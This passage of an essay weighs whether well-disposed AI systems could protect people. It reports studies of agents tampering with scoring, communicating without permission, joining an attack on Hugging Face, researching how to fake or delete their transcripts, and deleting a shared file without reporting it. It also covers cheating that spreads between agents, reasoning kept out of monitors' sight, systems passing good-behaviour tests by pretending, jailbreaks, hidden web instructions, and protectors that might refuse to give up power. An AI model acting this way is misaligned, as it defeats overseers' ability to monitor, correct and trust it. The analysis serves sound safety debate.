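Some evidence supports each view. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, from METR (2026), found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were communicating without permission joined the attack on Hugging Face. This shows that hundreds of agents can go wrong together. The other 500 or so didn't join, though some may never have had the opportunity.

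Comparisons between models show much more variety. The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

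| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the gaps between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance. Google's models differ from each other more than Google's best model differs from OpenAI's, so we may learn fairly little about how a system will behave from knowing who built it.

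However, cheating on tasks is not a measure of ill will, because a model that often cheats might never want to hurt anybody. In one of the scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That looks more like carelessness than hostility. A model could also care nothing for people without ever cheating.

The models may also differ in how often they misbehave while sharing the same underlying flaw. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on computer security tasks and found that all five took forbidden shortcuts without being prompted to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Whether future systems turn out well-disposed will probably be partly correlated, in which case 20 systems would give people a better chance of getting a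 well-disposed one than a single system would, but a much worse chance than 20 independent attempts would.

### Could a few systems hold most of the compute?

A few well-disposed systems would be most useful if they held most of the compute, which is quite plausible if we count all copies of a model as one system. A few technology companies already own a large share of the world's advanced AI hardware. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* estimated in early 2025 that four American companies had spent around $210 billion on infrastructure, mostly for AI. If one of these companies ran a single model on most of its machines, that model could have more compute than hundreds of smaller rivals combined.

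Sutskever imagined AIs running on continent-sized computer clusters, and he wanted to cap the power of such systems.

Concentrating most of the compute in one system has much the same effect as having all the systems turn out alike. Suppose one of the 20 systems holds 60% of the compute and has a 10% chance of being well-disposed. Well-disposed systems then have a 10% chance of holding most of the compute, compared with less than one in a million if all 20 had equal compute and their dispositions were independent. But there is also a 90% chance that a single system that is not well-disposed holds most of it.

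The owner of the hardware also may not decide how it is used. One company may own a data centre, a second may rent it to run a model, and the second company's customers may give the model its tasks. A well-disposed model could run on half the world's chips and spend nearly all of its time writing software for customers, leaving very little for protecting anyone. Developers often replace their models, so a well-disposed model that ran on most of the world's compute one year might run on none the next.

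Holding a large share of the hardware may not prevent others from building a dangerous system either. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that the final training run for its V3 model cost only about $6 million. Commenters on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* pointed out that the full development cost must have been much higher, because the company also ran many experiments. But if training keeps getting cheaper, small groups may be able to build systems that once required a giant company. They would still have far fewer chips to run copies on, which would make their systems easier to contain but might not stop one that had found a very destructive weapon.

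### How could anyone tell which systems are well-disposed?

People can't deliberately give more compute to the well-disposed systems unless they can identify them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are well-disposed and all of them pass a test of good behaviour. If a fifth of the other 900 pass by pretending, 280 systems pass and about 36% of those are well-disposed. A second test would help if it caught pretenders that the first missed, but a system clever enough to pass one test by pretending can probably pass another the same way.

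Developers now often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. This monitoring may become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of new models before release. In the underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

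In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that as models improve at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Further training can also give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. These are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

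Asking a model directly doesn't work very well either. When asked about their behaviour after the AISI tests, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web. Records of what a model did may not always be reliable. METR found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, because they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had solved the task.

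In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Boaz Barak argues that developers can make complex systems safe without fully understanding them, just as we can check whether a company obeys the law without knowing its employees' every thought. He thinks looking inside a model could still be useful, for example to find out which of two training methods produces more deception. Checking behavior works well for everyday conduct, but the question here depends on what a system would do once nobody could punish it, and the law-abiding company has never been in that position.

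People may not always need to identify the protectors. A well-disposed system that already has resources can offer other AIs a deal even if no human knows it is well-disposed. Identifying the protectors matters much more for a defence by force, because people then have to choose which systems to arm. If they choose badly, they could give most of the world's compute to a system that was only pretending to be well-disposed.

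### Would competition favour selfish systems?

Even if the first systems are well-disposed, they may lose ground to systems that aren't. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection applies to AIs as well as to living things. AIs will vary, the more successful ones will spread, and new versions will resemble the ones they came from. An AI that obeys the law will sometimes lose business to one that breaks it when it can avoid getting caught. Companies and armies that want to keep up will copy the second AI, even if nobody wants AIs to be selfish.

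According to a commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Hendrycks's view is that AIs start out aligned, people come to depend on them economically and believe their propaganda, and the AIs gradually evolve into something misaligned.

How fast this happens depends on how much the protectors give up by protecting people. Suppose well-disposed systems start with 60% of the compute and their rivals with 40%. The rivals' compute doubles every year, while the protectors' grows by only 90% because they spend some of their resources on defence. After t years, the protectors have

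1.5 × 0.95^t

times as much as their rivals, so they lose their majority after about eight years. But if caring about people reduced their yearly growth factor by only a billionth, it would take about 400 million years. Competition is therefore a much bigger threat to systems that spend heavily on defence than to the slight care that Greenblatt expects to survive it.

Selection also depends on what the rules reward. Suppose breaking the law allows an AI to end each year with 10% more than a law-abiding rival, but there is a 20% chance that somebody catches it and takes half of what it has. On average it ends the year with

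1.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.99

times as much as the rival, so crime no longer pays. Protectors with most of the power could enforce rules like this and might keep their majority indefinitely. If they waited until they had lost it, they would probably be too late.

Selection could also act more slowly on software than on living things. Genes mutate at random between generations, while an AI can copy itself exactly and check the copy for errors. Exact copying would preserve its values, but an AI that never changed would fall behind newer designs.

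### Can bad behaviour spread to good systems?

Protectors could also change through contact with other systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on shared tasks and could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated.

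The cheating also carried over to new work. Agents were given a different problem with no record of anyone's submissions. Of those that had earlier seen a cheating submission accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated.

If worse behaviour spreads in the same way, systems that were well-disposed for independent reasons could still fail together. Only 2% of the agents without a cheating neighbour cheated, so limiting what agents see of each other's work could protect them, but a group of protectors would need to share information to coordinate a defence. It is also unclear how much we can infer about deeper values from this result. An agent may copy a shortcut because it thinks the shortcut is an accepted way of doing the task, without deciding that people no longer matter.

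### Could an AI lose its good values by improving itself?

Instrumental convergence, which makes misaligned AIs dangerous, could also help well-disposed AIs stay that way. An AI that wants to protect people has the same reason to keep its goals as one that wants to make paperclips, because a future version that didn't care about people would let them die.

But wanting to keep a goal doesn't guarantee success. Each time an AI redesigns itself or builds a successor, it has to solve its own version of the alignment problem. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving its care for people, the chance that the care survives 50 redesigns is

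0.99^50 ≈ 61%.

To raise this to about 95%, the AI would need a 99.9% chance each time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a similarly demanding standard. Even if young AIs assure us that they want people to flourish, keeping people happy and free also has to be the most efficient way for their descendants to get what they want.

A careful AI could keep its old version running to inspect the new one, and refuse to hand over power until it was satisfied. It would probably be better at this than human developers. But the inspections would take time, and an AI in a close race with rivals might decide that a small risk to its values was safer than falling behind. Protectors with a large lead could be more careful, which is another reason why it matters who comes first.

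### Could someone steal or capture the protectors?

Someone could also steal a copy of a well-disposed system and retrain it for harmful purposes. The experiments with bad advice and flawed code suggest that a little narrow training can sometimes make a system behave much worse. The original would still exist, but it would face an opponent with access to all of its methods.

An attacker may not need to steal anything. Gray Swan also measures how often people can trick models into helping with biological weapons. A single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards about 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within 24. A company that watches for repeated attempts can close the attacker's account long before that, but not if the attacker has a private copy.

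Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting these attacks, as Faisal notes, even though they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. The most honest agent isn't necessarily the hardest to hijack, and a good protector would need to be both. If all the protectors were copies of one model, a trick that worked on one could work on them all.

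### What would stop the protectors from ruling?

A group of AI systems that could stop every hostile AI, including ones that people haven't built yet, could probably also stop people from doing almost anything. Even if the protectors were kind, humans would be disempowered unless the protectors chose to give them a say.

One solution is to build protectors that obey people. Barak prefers this approach but acknowledges its drawbacks in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. An AI that always follows clear orders wouldn't overrule its commanders to save the world. This rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Barak would therefore keep humans in charge of some jobs.

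Obedience also means that the protectors serve whoever gives the orders, which could be one government or a few executives. Rulers with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear from anyone, and so no reason to listen. King Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home but a brutal tyrant in the Congo, where nobody could hold him to account. Some people think the danger is smaller than it sounds, because rulers have often been cruel out of fear of rivals, and these rulers would have no rivals to fear and plenty to give away. Most people might be decent rulers, but a superintelligence could keep the exceptions in power forever.

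One commenter on Barak's post wanted AIs to care about people as well as follow rules, because we can't always put what we want into words. The commenter thought developers could keep such an AI from deceiving people for their own good by giving honesty a high enough priority. Barak agreed that AIs should care, but still wanted the rules to come first. An AI that cared might refuse to serve a tyrant, but it might also refuse to give up power if it thought people would misuse that power.

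Dividing power among several protectors could reduce both dangers. Suppose five systems from different developers guard humanity, and at least three must agree before they use force. If each has an independent 5% chance of going bad, the chance that three or more go bad is only about 0.12%. If either all of them go bad or none do, it is still 5%. Requiring agreement would also slow the protectors down, which could be fatal if an attack took minutes. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that people designed government as a never-ending fight between three parts, and the delays this causes are partly intended.

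He also considered giving every person an AI that does what its owner wants. It could earn money for its owner, argue for their interests in politics, and send them short reports. He worried that people would simply approve the reports and stop taking part, which he called a precarious position. He offered a solution he disliked, which was for people to become partly AI through a much more advanced version of today's brain implants. They would then understand whatever their AIs understood and could stay involved in decisions. But this would protect only people who agreed to the change, and if the implants also altered what they wanted, it might be hard to say whether humans were still in charge.
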